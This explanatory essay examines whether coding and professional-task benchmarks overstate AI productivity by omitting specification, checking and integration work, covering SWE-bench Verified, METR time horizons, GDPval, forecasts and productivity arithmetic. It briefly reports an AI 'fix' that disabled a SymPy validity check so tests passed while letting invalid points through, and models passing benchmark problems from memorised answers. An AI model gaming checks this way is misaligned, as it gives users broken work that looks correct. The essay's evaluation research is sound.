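# Do task benchmarks overstate AI productivity by leaving out the work of specifying and checking?

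## What do task benchmarks measure, and what work do they leave out?

A task benchmark is a fixed set of problems with stated instructions and a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Many of the benchmarks cited in arguments about automation use an automated grader, a program (usually a set of software tests) that marks each answer right or wrong without human judgement. This makes the benchmarks easy to rerun, so developers can compare each new model's score with the last one's. Forecasters also use the scores, for example to estimate an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that the system completes at a stated success rate.

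Besides solving stated problems, paid work includes finding out what is wanted, checking the result, fitting it into what already exists and taking responsibility for it afterwards. Whether benchmarks overstate AI's productivity depends on how much of a job this other work takes up, and on whether AI speeds it up too. Software is the natural place to look first, because it has some of the most widely used task benchmarks and open-source programmers leave a public record of how each change came about.

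### From a complaint to a released fix

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes how a software change usually gets released. Users and developers post bug reports and requests on a project's issue tracker and discuss there what the software should do. Once they agree, a developer takes the issue, writes the change on a separate branch of the code and submits a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared code. Other developers review it, ask for modifications and eventually merge it into the main version. Later the project packages its accumulated changes as a numbered release.

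In one case from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a user of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, noticed that one of its text-processing tools accepted a setting named "copy" but ignored it. The user posted links to the relevant lines and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?", without requesting a particular change. The developers could have made the setting work, deleted it, or replied that they had intended the behaviour. They chose to keep ignoring it and to warn anyone who used it that it did nothing and would be removed. They settled the wording of that warning only while discussing the pull request. The warning gave version 0.22 as the start of the change, which the release notes, scikit-learn's *Version 0.22* (2019), date to 3 December 2019. It gave version 0.24 as the end of support for the setting, so the developers would still have to remove it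 later.

The fix in this story took little programming. Deciding what it should be seems harder, and is an example of specification work, which means finding out and stating what is wanted, including unwritten context. Verification work is checking, by review as well as testing, that a result is correct and good enough to use. Integration work is fitting a result into the larger product, then releasing and maintaining it. These kinds of work don't follow a neat order, and the scikit-learn developers were still specifying the fix during review.

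SWE-bench Verified, for about two years a standard yardstick for AI programming, covers this sequence very unevenly.

| Stage | In an ordinary project | In SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying the request | Users and developers discuss it | Supplied, as a written issue that reviewers judged clear |
| Writing the code | A developer | Tested |
| Testing | The developer writes and runs tests | Supplied, as hidden tests from the original human fix |
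| Submitting a pull request | The developer explains the change | Dropped; the AI hands in a bare code edit |
| Review | Other developers | Dropped; the automated grader stands in |
| Revision | The developer responds to comments | Dropped |
| Merge and release | The project's maintainers | Dropped |
| Upkeep | Whoever is around later | Dropped |

### How the benchmark is built and graded

The problems come from an earlier and larger set, *SWE-bench*, for which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular open-source Python projects. They kept a pull request only if the project had merged it, it resolved a posted issue, and it changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests and required at least one that failed before the fix and passed after it, which left 2,294 problems. The team reasoned that a good benchmark must be hard for existing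 models, yet its answers must be easy to verify.

Each condition leaves out some ordinary work. Since the project merged the change, somebody had already decided that the complaint deserved action, so complaints that developers closed as misunderstandings, or argued over and abandoned, cannot appear. Since the pull request came with tests, somebody had already turned the agreed behaviour into something a computer can check. An AI system taking the benchmark starts after both steps are done.

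The system receives the text of the issue and a copy of the code as it stood just before the fix. The task is still demanding because the system has to find the right place in the code before it can repair anything. In the original set, the average issue is 195 words long and the average codebase has 438,000 lines, of which the human fix changed about 33. The system then edits the files without seeing the tests. The grader runs two groups of tests. "Fail-to-pass" tests failed on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. "Pass-to-pass" tests passed before and should still pass, which catches damage to other features. The answer counts as correct only if every test in both groups passes. The pass-to-pass tests are the only part of the benchmark that touches integration work, and they check only whether the old features still run.

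In 2024 OpenAI set out to remove faulty problems from SWE-bench because it suspected they were making AI systems look worse than they were. It had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of the problems, with three developers on each, and discarded a problem if any one of the three found a serious fault. The developers flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for descriptions too vague to be a fair test. The review eliminated 68.3% of the problems. OpenAI chose 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified, on which its GPT-4o scored 33.2%, compared with 16% on the original set.

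This was sensible for measuring capability. If the tests require a warning with exact wording that the developers agreed on in a conversation the AI cannot read, failing them is not evidence of a lack of skill. But vague descriptions are common in paid work, and a programmer who gets one asks somebody. The 38.3% figure probably overstates how often descriptions are too vague, because an objection from one of three reviewers was enough and the reviewers did not always know the projects well. It is still strikingly high, given that people eventually resolved every issue in the set.

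The problems that passed the screening are mostly short bug fixes. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI, cites an Amazon analysis that classed 87% of them as bug fixes and 9% as feature requests. Reviewers judged that an experienced engineer who knew the code could finish about 90% of them within an hour. Nearly half of the problems come from a single project, the web framework Django. Brand and Denain consider the selection necessary, but describe the result as "not the messy reality most engineers face in their day-to-day work".

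### Why it is now a historical measure

Scores on SWE-bench Verified no longer separate the leading models. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, lists a top score of 97.0% on its *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard as of 1 September 2026. The top-scoring model solved 90% of the 42 problems that reviewers had estimated would take one to four hours. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new releases because performance has saturated. When Jimenez and colleagues introduced the original SWE-bench in 2023, the best model resolved 1.96% of its problems.

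SWE-bench Verified has problems besides saturation. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, usually tests that required details the description never mentioned, such as a specific function name. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce, for some problems, the published human fix or the exact wording of the description, because the models had seen some of the benchmark during training.

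Together, these figures make the newest scores hard to interpret. The audit implies that about 82 of the 500 problems have faults that should make them extremely difficult or impossible to solve from the description. The leading model's score of 97% means it failed only 15 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82, assuming that Vals AI grades with the same tests. Better models may be better at guessing a project's conventions, but memory surely accounts for some of these passes. OpenAI found one example in which its GPT-5.2 model was working on a Django problem whose tests required a parameter the description didn't mention. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which Django version had introduced that parameter.

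OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026 and recommended a successor with longer tasks, SWE-Bench Pro, but that recommendation did not last the year. Leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on the successor's public problems in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the successor's tasks were broken. OpenAI's explanation is that people wrote these issues and pull requests for each other, often during long exchanges between contributors and maintainers, so the pieces do not reliably fit together as clean, isolated tasks. The repeated trouble in repairing such benchmarks is some evidence that a written request seldom contains everything its author and readers knew.

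### Three claims about what a score overstates

Critics of benchmarks often conflate three claims: that a score overstates capability, that it overstates usefulness, and that it overstates economic output. These claims need different evidence, and any one can be true while the others are false.

A benchmark overstates capability when the AI cannot do even the stated task as often as its score suggests. This can happen because the AI has memorised answers or because the tests are weak. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) rechecked the passing answers of three AI coding tools on SWE-bench Verified. The official grader runs only the test files that the original human fix had changed. When the researchers ran each project's full set of tests, 7.8% of the passing answers failed. They also generated new tests to expose differences from the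 human fix, and inspected a sample of the answers that behaved differently. One of these was meant to fix a bug in the mathematics library SymPy, which wrongly rejected valid points as having imaginary coordinates. The AI had switched off the check under the conditions in the complaint, which removed the error message but also let invalid points through. The researchers estimated the total inflation at about 6 percentage points.

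That is a modest correction, and other errors lower scores. Tests can reject good answers, and a model can be held back by a clumsy scaffold, the software through which it opens files and runs commands. OpenAI noted that the same GPT-4 model scored 2.7% with one scaffold and 28.3% with another on a smaller version of SWE-bench. The evidence on capability alone gives no strong reason to dismiss benchmark progress. Brand and Denain acknowledged that the benchmark is narrow, but still held that saturating it would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium issues in Python projects by themselves.

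Even when an AI can do a benchmark's tasks, its score can overstate how much a person gains from using it, because someone still has to specify the task, check the answer and put it to use. Even a flawless benchmark would have this problem, since its designers have already specified the tasks and its grader checks the answers automatically. Jimenez and colleagues cautioned that passing tests is not enough, because AI-written code was often less complete, efficient or readable than human code. The direct check is to ask a project's maintainers whether they would accept the answers that pass.

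The claim about economic output concerns totals. Even if each AI-written change is useful, the number of finished products might grow much less than the number of changes because some other stage holds them up. Demirer and colleagues tracked more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and estimate that adopting interactive coding agents raised lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%. This gap is not evidence that the agents write bad code, since excellent code waiting for review could also produce it.

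OpenAI's screening in 2024 removed unfair problems, which brought GPT-4o's score closer to the model's real ability at clearly stated tasks. But it also removed the problems that most resembled a vague request from a colleague, so the score became a poorer guide to how much the model would help at work.

### Which kinds of work benchmarks cover

AI's effect on economic output also depends on how much of the economy's work resembles benchmark tasks. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that act step by step in an environment such as a web browser or a codebase. The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks, of which the team sampled 10,288. A language model matched each sampled task to entries in O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and work activities. Human annotators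 checked a subset and agreed with about nine in ten matches. The team then compared the spread of tasks with US employment and pay data.

Benchmark tasks are concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Several of the neglected occupations are mostly desk work. The team estimates that 88% of management work is digital, but management supplies 1.4% of the benchmark examples. For legal work the figures are 70% and 0.3%, and for architecture and engineering they are 71% and 0.7%. Benchmarks also concentrate on certain activities within jobs, mainly getting information and working with computers. They rarely cover dealing with other people, which is part of most occupations.

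Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to researchers favouring fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to verify. This explanation is an inference, because the team mapped where the tasks are but did not measure how hard each kind of work is to specify or check. It is plausible, though, given how SWE-bench came about. The counts also exclude single-step tests, which the team says already cover parts of some neglected fields, and do not reflect that software can automate work in other occupations.

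GDPval, a set of 220 professional tasks from OpenAI, covers the broadest range of jobs and skills of the 43 benchmarks in the collection. Specialists in each field write its tasks, and trained reviewers grade each answer as a whole, an approach that OpenAI describes as resource-intensive.

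## How do forecasters get from benchmark results to predictions of automation?

Benchmark scores cannot rise past 100%, and points on different benchmarks are not equivalent. Forecasters therefore convert results into a measure that can keep growing and has meaning outside the test, usually human working time. Some extrapolate the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Others estimate when AI will master a benchmark and add time for whatever the benchmark leaves out. Economists tend to estimate how much time AI saves on each task and add up the savings. Each method needs an assumption about specification, verification and integration work, though forecasters rarely use those terms.

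### Extrapolating time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon as a common scale for tasks of very different difficulty. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. A task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for simulating financial trades run 30 times faster. As in SWE-bench, every task has written instructions and is scored automatically.

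METR also paid professionals with about five years' relevant experience to attempt the tasks, and recorded more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. For 21 tasks METR had no human times and used its researchers' estimates. Each AI system then made about eight attempts at each task, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve) that predicts the AI's success from the logarithm of the task's length:

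p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the AI's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The researchers fit h and β separately to each AI system's results. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), which for the models in the paper was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. If its 80% horizon was five times shorter, or 22 minutes, the curve gives it a 22% chance of succeeding at an eight-hour task.

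The last step is to plot the horizons against the models' release dates. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds. From GPT-2 to o3, released in 2025, the horizon doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that the horizon would reach 167 hours, a month of work, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They concluded that AI would automate many month-long software tasks by then if the results generalise to real tasks.

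### Whose hours, and what 50% means

The people METR timed were skilled but new to the projects. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues in METR's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than its maintainers. The AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would.

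A time horizon therefore includes time an outsider spends getting oriented. Based on the ratios of outsiders' to maintainers' completion times, an AI with an eight-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing jobs that a maintainer would finish in roughly 30 to 95 minutes. The sample was small, and the ratio is probably different for other kinds of work, but it is the closest the method comes to measuring how much time unwritten context saves.

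A 50% horizon of two hours means that an AI is predicted to succeed on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. It doesn't mean that the AI completes half of each task, or that it has an even chance on every one. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If users could tell in advance which tasks the AI would always get right, they could delegate those without checking the results. Otherwise they have to check everything.

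The value of a 50% success rate depends on how hard the output is to check. If tests can check it in seconds, a user can rerun the AI until something passes. If mistakes are expensive and hard to spot, people may need a success rate of 98% or more before delegating saves them anything. METR does not publish horizons at 99% success, because measuring them would take many more tasks and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. Doubling the horizon doesn't halve the human work, because although the AI may need help half as often, its failures on longer tasks are likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix.

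METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. Besides the missing context, it gives two reasons. Its tasks come mainly from software and neighbouring fields, and most jobs involve other people and have goals that no program can score.

### The figures for November 2026

In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of any public model at up to 27 hours. They used a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers because METR's old set had too few long tasks to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news report on the update, gives the horizon as about a working week, which is generous, since 27 hours is about three and a half eight-hour days. Faisal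 also reports that models still fell short of people on the judgement-heavy tasks that METR tried separately.

Going from 27 hours to a month of work takes 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach a month in about September 2027, or about May 2028 at the older rate of 207 days per doubling.

Individual horizons are much less certain than these dates suggest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on the older tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In a note on its methods, METR attributes most of this uncertainty to the choice of tasks. Without the publicly available tasks, the model's horizon drops from 12 hours to just over 7. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and can double the 80% horizons. Human times are also noisy. METR estimates that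 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length.

The doubling time has held up better than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remained untested.

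That matters more now, because according to Faisal most of the human times in the new set are estimates. An error that is the same at every task length would not change the trend, but one that grows with length would make progress look faster or slower than it is. Equal steps on the scale may also not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

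### Why a large gap can make a small difference to the date

If a forecaster accepts every caveat about context and compares AI with maintainers, horizons shrink by a factor of 5 to 18, or 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, this delays the forecast by 8 to 15 months. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds another 7 to 9 months, if the four-to-sixfold ratio between those two horizons still holds. These corrections greatly reduce estimates of what AI can do today but move the forecast date fairly little, which explains how people can agree that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities and still expect automation soon.

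The argument works only if the gap stays a constant multiple. Kwa and colleagues found some evidence that it does. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the AI is working. The AI systems did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both halves. However, a program scored the AI's work on all of these tasks, so the results provide little evidence about work whose quality people have to judge. The researchers did not rule out much slower improvement on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job.

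However, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so can easily train models on them. Epoch AI cautions that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap is already more than thirtyfold and widening. If the gap widens as fast as the horizon grows, the extrapolation gives no date for automation.

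### Models that add time for the gap

Forecasters use timeline models to try to estimate the gap between benchmark results and automation explicitly. The best-known models come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that in April 2025 published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group as calling METR's tasks "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

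Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic used a method they called benchmarks and gaps for the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027*. They first predicted when AI would match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Then they listed what would still separate such an AI from a "superhuman coder", which could do the work of a leading AI company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. The gaps included handling longer tasks, bigger codebases, several projects at once and specialised knowledge, as well as lowering the cost. They estimated how many months AI developers would need to close each gap at the current pace. Their model repeatedly drew a time for each gap from a range of possible values, added up the times, and shortened the total to allow for AI speeding up the research.

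Much of the specification and verification work falls within one gap on the list, the step from projects with clear instructions and ready-made tests to projects with only a vague description and no tests. Lifland's central estimate for this step was about six months, with a range from less than one month to almost four years, and Lifland presented it as a guess. An AI that can handle long projects with feedback has probably learned most of what it needs for vaguer ones, but progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly brought less practical benefit than Lifland expected. A reader who gives more weight to that shortfall could reasonably estimate several years, and the benchmark data would not contradict it.

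The group's later AI Futures Model, released at the end of 2025, handles this differently. It extrapolates METR's time horizon to a threshold at which an AI could replace all of a company's human programmers. A modeller who thinks benchmark tasks are much tidier than real ones sets that threshold higher, perhaps at years of human work. METR's tasks involve no collaboration or back-and-forth with a manager, so they offer little guidance on where to set the threshold, and members of the group disagree about it.

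A second parameter, which determines whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, matters at least as much. Changing it can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. With one team member's settings from early 2026, assuming that every doubling is equally hard gave a prediction of 2035.

In February 2026 a METR researcher published what METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a simplified version of this model. Instead of time horizons, it tracks f, the share of AI research work that AI has automated. Researchers work 1/(1 − f) times as fast as they would without AI, so automating half the work doubles their speed and automating nine tenths makes them ten times as fast. The specifying and checking that benchmarks leave out is part of the 1 − f that people still do. The modeller estimates f from how much AI speeds researchers up today,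 and also has to choose how quickly f will rise. The published version projected 99% automation around 2032.

Uplift estimates can account better for the work that benchmarks omit, because a good measurement of uplift includes the time people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking. But uplift is hard to measure. METR reported in the same month that its controlled trials of uplift had become unreliable, partly because some developers would no longer take part, or would leave out tasks, if they might have to work without AI.

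By November 2026 the AI Futures Project had also moved from benchmarks towards direct estimates of acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, started from METR's judgement that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, and kept only the model runs that matched. In the median run, AI reaches the level of a "superhuman AI researcher" in February 2027. At that point a company would rather keep its AI systems and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI.

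Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. One extends a trend in how much faster employees say they work with AI, though Lifland and colleagues warn that such reports may be too optimistic.

A speedup in the whole company's progress already reflects slow reviews, unclear goals and anything else that held the staff back. The forecast still depends on the assumption that AI will keep taking over the work people do now at about the recent rate or faster. AI presumably took over the easiest parts of the job first, so that assumption may fail where specification and verification make up most of the remaining work.

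### Adding up time savings task by task

Economists usually want to know how much more the economy will produce, and they can estimate this without predicting when full automation will happen. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, set out a widely used calculation in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* in 2024. It uses a standard result, Hulten's theorem, to estimate the gain in total factor productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital. The gain is roughly the affected tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

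Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value. That figure came from people and a language model rating descriptions of tasks, so benchmark scores influenced it at most indirectly. Acemoglu assumed that using AI would be cost-effective for 23% of these tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of the economy. Experiments on writing and customer support suggested labour savings of 27%, or about 14.4% of total costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade.

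Acemoglu then argued that even this might be too high, because the experiments covered work that is easy to learn. In harder work, the right action depends on context and there is no objective measure of success. Assuming smaller savings on such tasks lowered the estimate to 0.53%. These smaller savings are how the calculation accounts for the omitted work of specifying and checking. Their size was also a judgement, and the result depends heavily on the 4.6%, which reflects AI's abilities and prices a few years ago.

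Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory of Anthropic replaced the experimental savings with usage data in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (November 2025). They sampled 100,000 conversations and had Claude, Anthropic's own model, estimate how long each task would take a skilled person alone and how long it took with AI. By Claude's estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and the typical time saving was around 80%. Tamkin and McCrory matched the tasks to occupations, weighted them by wages, and applied Hulten's theorem. They concluded that the AI models of the time could raise US labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year for a decade if the whole economy adopted them over that period, and that better models would raise the figure.

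An 80% saving is far higher than the 27% Acemoglu used, and much of the difference may come from work done after the chat. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledged that a conversation does not show the time people spend on the task elsewhere, including time spent checking Claude's work. For example, if a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes in the chat, the saving is 80%, but if the user then spends another 30 minutes checking the answer and fitting it into a document, the saving falls to 47%.

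In January 2026 Anthropic revised the estimate to allow for tasks that Claude fails. Multiplying the savings by estimated success rates lowered the gain from 1.8 percentage points a year to between about 1.0 and 1.2, depending on which Anthropic product the data came from. Claude estimated the success rates too, from the same transcripts. The revision excludes savings from failed tasks, but it still omits the time people spend finding out which tasks failed.

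## How much can the omitted work limit the gain?

An AI can score perfectly on a benchmark and still barely speed up a job if the benchmark covers only a small part of that job. The gain can largely be worked out by arithmetic, though the inputs are often guesses.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of a whole process when only one part of it gets faster. If that part takes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes k times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

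1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

In a hypothetical ten-hour job, execution, meaning producing the thing once somebody knows what is wanted, takes four hours. Specification, verification and integration take the other six. An AI that doubles the speed of execution shortens the job to eight hours, making it 1.25 times as fast overall. An AI that executes ten times as fast shortens it to 6.4 hours, or 1.56 times as fast. Even if execution took no time, the job would still take six hours, which is 24 minutes less than with the tenfold speed-up and 1.67 times as fast as the original.

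*Amdahl's law and agentic coding* gives the example of a cook who chops vegetables for 15 minutes and roasts them for 45. Buying pre-cut vegetables reduces the preparation to one minute, but dinner is ready only 23% sooner. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly estimates that writing code is about 20% of a developer's job and concludes that perfect, instant code would bring a 20% speed-up. More precisely, it would save 20% of the time, which would let the developer do 25% more work. If debugging counts as part of writing code and adds another 10 to 20% of the job, the limit rises to between 43% and 67% more work.

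### Delegating a single task

Amdahl's law takes the AI's work to be correct. Someone who hands a task to an AI also has to allow for failures. Let h be the time the person would need to do the task alone, s the time to write the instructions, v the time to check the result, and p the chance that the AI succeeds. Suppose that the person always notices a failure and then does the task by hand. The person spends s + v every time, and spends h as well in a fraction 1 − p of cases, so the expected time is

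s + v + (1 − p)h

This is less than h only if p is greater than (s + v)/h.

If a task takes an hour by hand, and using AI means spending 10 minutes writing instructions, 20 minutes checking the result and redoing the task by hand the 20% of the time the AI fails, the expected time is 10 + 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 42 minutes. That is 1.43 times as fast as working alone. At these times, the AI must succeed more than half the time to save time overall.

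| Case | Expected time | Speed compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| h = 60, s = 10, v = 20, p = 0.8 | 42 minutes | 1.43 times |
| The AI succeeds half the time | 60 minutes | 1.00 times |
| The AI always succeeds | 30 minutes | 2.00 times |
| Instructions and checking take half as long, p = 0.8 | 27 minutes | 2.22 times |
| Checking takes twice as long, p = 0.8 | 62 minutes | 0.97 times |

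A benchmark score is at best an estimate of p. In this example, AI with an 80% score saves 30% of the time, though the score might suggest that it can take over 80% of the work. Halving the time for instructions and checking would help more here than making the AI perfect.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied the same rule to OpenAI's set of professional tasks, leaving out s. Experts averaged 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt, so the AI has to succeed at least 27% of the time for the expert to avoid losing time. GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the experts, and graders preferred its work in 39.0% of comparisons. After adding the time to review and redo work, the paper estimated that an expert using GPT-5 would be 1.12 times as fast as one working alone. It estimated that an expert using the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons,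 would be slower than one working alone, even though the model was 327 times as fast as the experts.

The experts had already written full instructions for the benchmark. If writing them takes someone more than about 44 minutes, GPT-5's gain disappears. But when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to infer the missing context. So s and p are linked, and a benchmark with complete instructions measures p at its most favourable.

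However, the calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that the expert redoes every task on which the human version was better. When other experts looked at GPT-5's losing answers, they rated only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic, and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". If the expert redid only the bad and catastrophic ones, they would redo about 18% of tasks instead of 61%, and would work about 2.2 times as fast as without AI. The gain therefore depends heavily on how good the work has to be.

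One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* updates the calculation for GPT-5.2, which tied or beat the experts 72% of the time, and estimates a saving of about three hours on a seven-hour task. GDPval's average times give the same result (0.72 × 404 − 109 = 182 minutes). Once the success rate is past the threshold, further progress on the benchmark does save more time. With these averages, the expert can work at most 3.7 times as fast as when working alone, and reaches that speed only if the AI never fails and the expert only reviews.

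A person can run the AI again after a failure instead of giving up on it. In the one-hour example, if the instructions need writing only once, the expected time falls from 42 minutes to 10 + 20/0.8 = 35 minutes. This calculation holds only if each attempt has an independent 80% chance of success. As METR found with GPT-5, a model may always succeed on some tasks and always fail on others of similar length. On a task it always fails, each retry wastes another 20 minutes of checking.

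### When errors slip through

Suppose the check catches only a fraction q of the failures, and each one it misses costs L minutes to put right later. The expected time becomes

s + v + (1 − p)(qh + (1 − q)L)

If the check in the one-hour example catches 70% of failures, the person spends 38.4 minutes per task instead of 42, because there is less to redo. But 6% of the delegated tasks now contain an unnoticed error. If each missed error takes six hours to fix, delegation saves no time overall. If each takes eight hours, the expected time per task is 67 minutes, longer than the hour it takes by hand.

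A fair comparison has to include people's mistakes as well as the AI's. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives both the worker and the AI a success rate, and lets the worker choose how much effort to spend on checking. In its illustrative settings, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, so delegating without checking lowers the success rate by ten percentage points. With a check that catches 70% of the AI's errors, the paper's formula gives a success rate of 83%. The check has to catch at least 38% of errors for delegation to match the worker's own success rate.

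Their main result concerns incentives. A worker does all the checking but often bears only part of the loss from a mistake. Suppose in the one-hour example a missed error loses the company a full day, including one hour of the worker's time. By skipping the check, the worker cuts their own expected time from 42 minutes to 22 but raises the company's expected time per task from 67 minutes to 106, compared with 60 without AI. The worker spent only ten minutes on the task, so a record of time spent would show a sixfold speed-up.

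Huang and colleagues prove that workers can over-delegate in this way even when they are rational and know how reliable the AI is. Small differences in how well people check can shift them abruptly from checking carefully to not checking at all. A better AI can also lower the quality of some workers' output because it makes checking seem less worthwhile. Their model is theoretical, so it doesn't show how common this is.

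### A model with several stages

Most products pass through several stages before anyone can use them, often in different people's hands. Demirer and colleagues model software as a chain in which lines of code become files, files become commits (saved bundles of changes), and commits become pull requests, projects and finally releases. At each stage after the first, output depends on what arrives from the stage below and on the work that people or AI do at the stage itself:

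y_n = [α y_(n−1)^ρ + (1 − α) e_n^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here y_n is the output of stage n, e_n is the effective work done there, and α is the weight on the material from the stage below. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. When σ is well below 1, extra code is a poor substitute for review, and the two have to grow together. When σ is above 1, plenty of code can largely make up for too little review.

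AI can raise e_n in two ways. With augmentation, people still do the work but get more done per hour, as when autocomplete suggests the rest of a line. With partial automation, the AI produces the output and people review it, and e_n is the smaller of the AI's output and φ times the hours of review. If a developer needs 60 minutes to write a change and 20 minutes to review one, φ is 3. The AI can then at most triple output at that stage, because any further output goes unused until someone reviews it. Full automation is the limit in which φ becomes infinite and no review is needed.

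Now suppose that AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, while the work at the next stage stays the same. The next stage's output grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

where θ is the percentage by which that output rises, to begin with, for each 1% more material from below. When σ is below 1, this factor has a ceiling even if A is infinite:

(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ−1))

With θ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, ρ is −3. Doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an infinite amount raises it by about 26%, so the first doubling brings most of the possible gain. If later stages work the same way, the 26% gain shrinks to 10% at the following stage and to less than 5% at the one after that.

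Hulten's theorem, the basis of Acemoglu's calculation, is exact for changes of this size only when σ is 1. In that case, doubling the code would raise the next stage's output by 41% instead of 21%. The ceiling also rises steeply with σ. With θ still at 0.5, output can at most double at σ = 0.5 and increase eightfold at σ = 0.75, and there is no ceiling when σ is 1 or more. Demirer and colleagues fitted σ at about 0.25 for software, but θ near 0.75, which puts the ceiling for a single stage at 59%.

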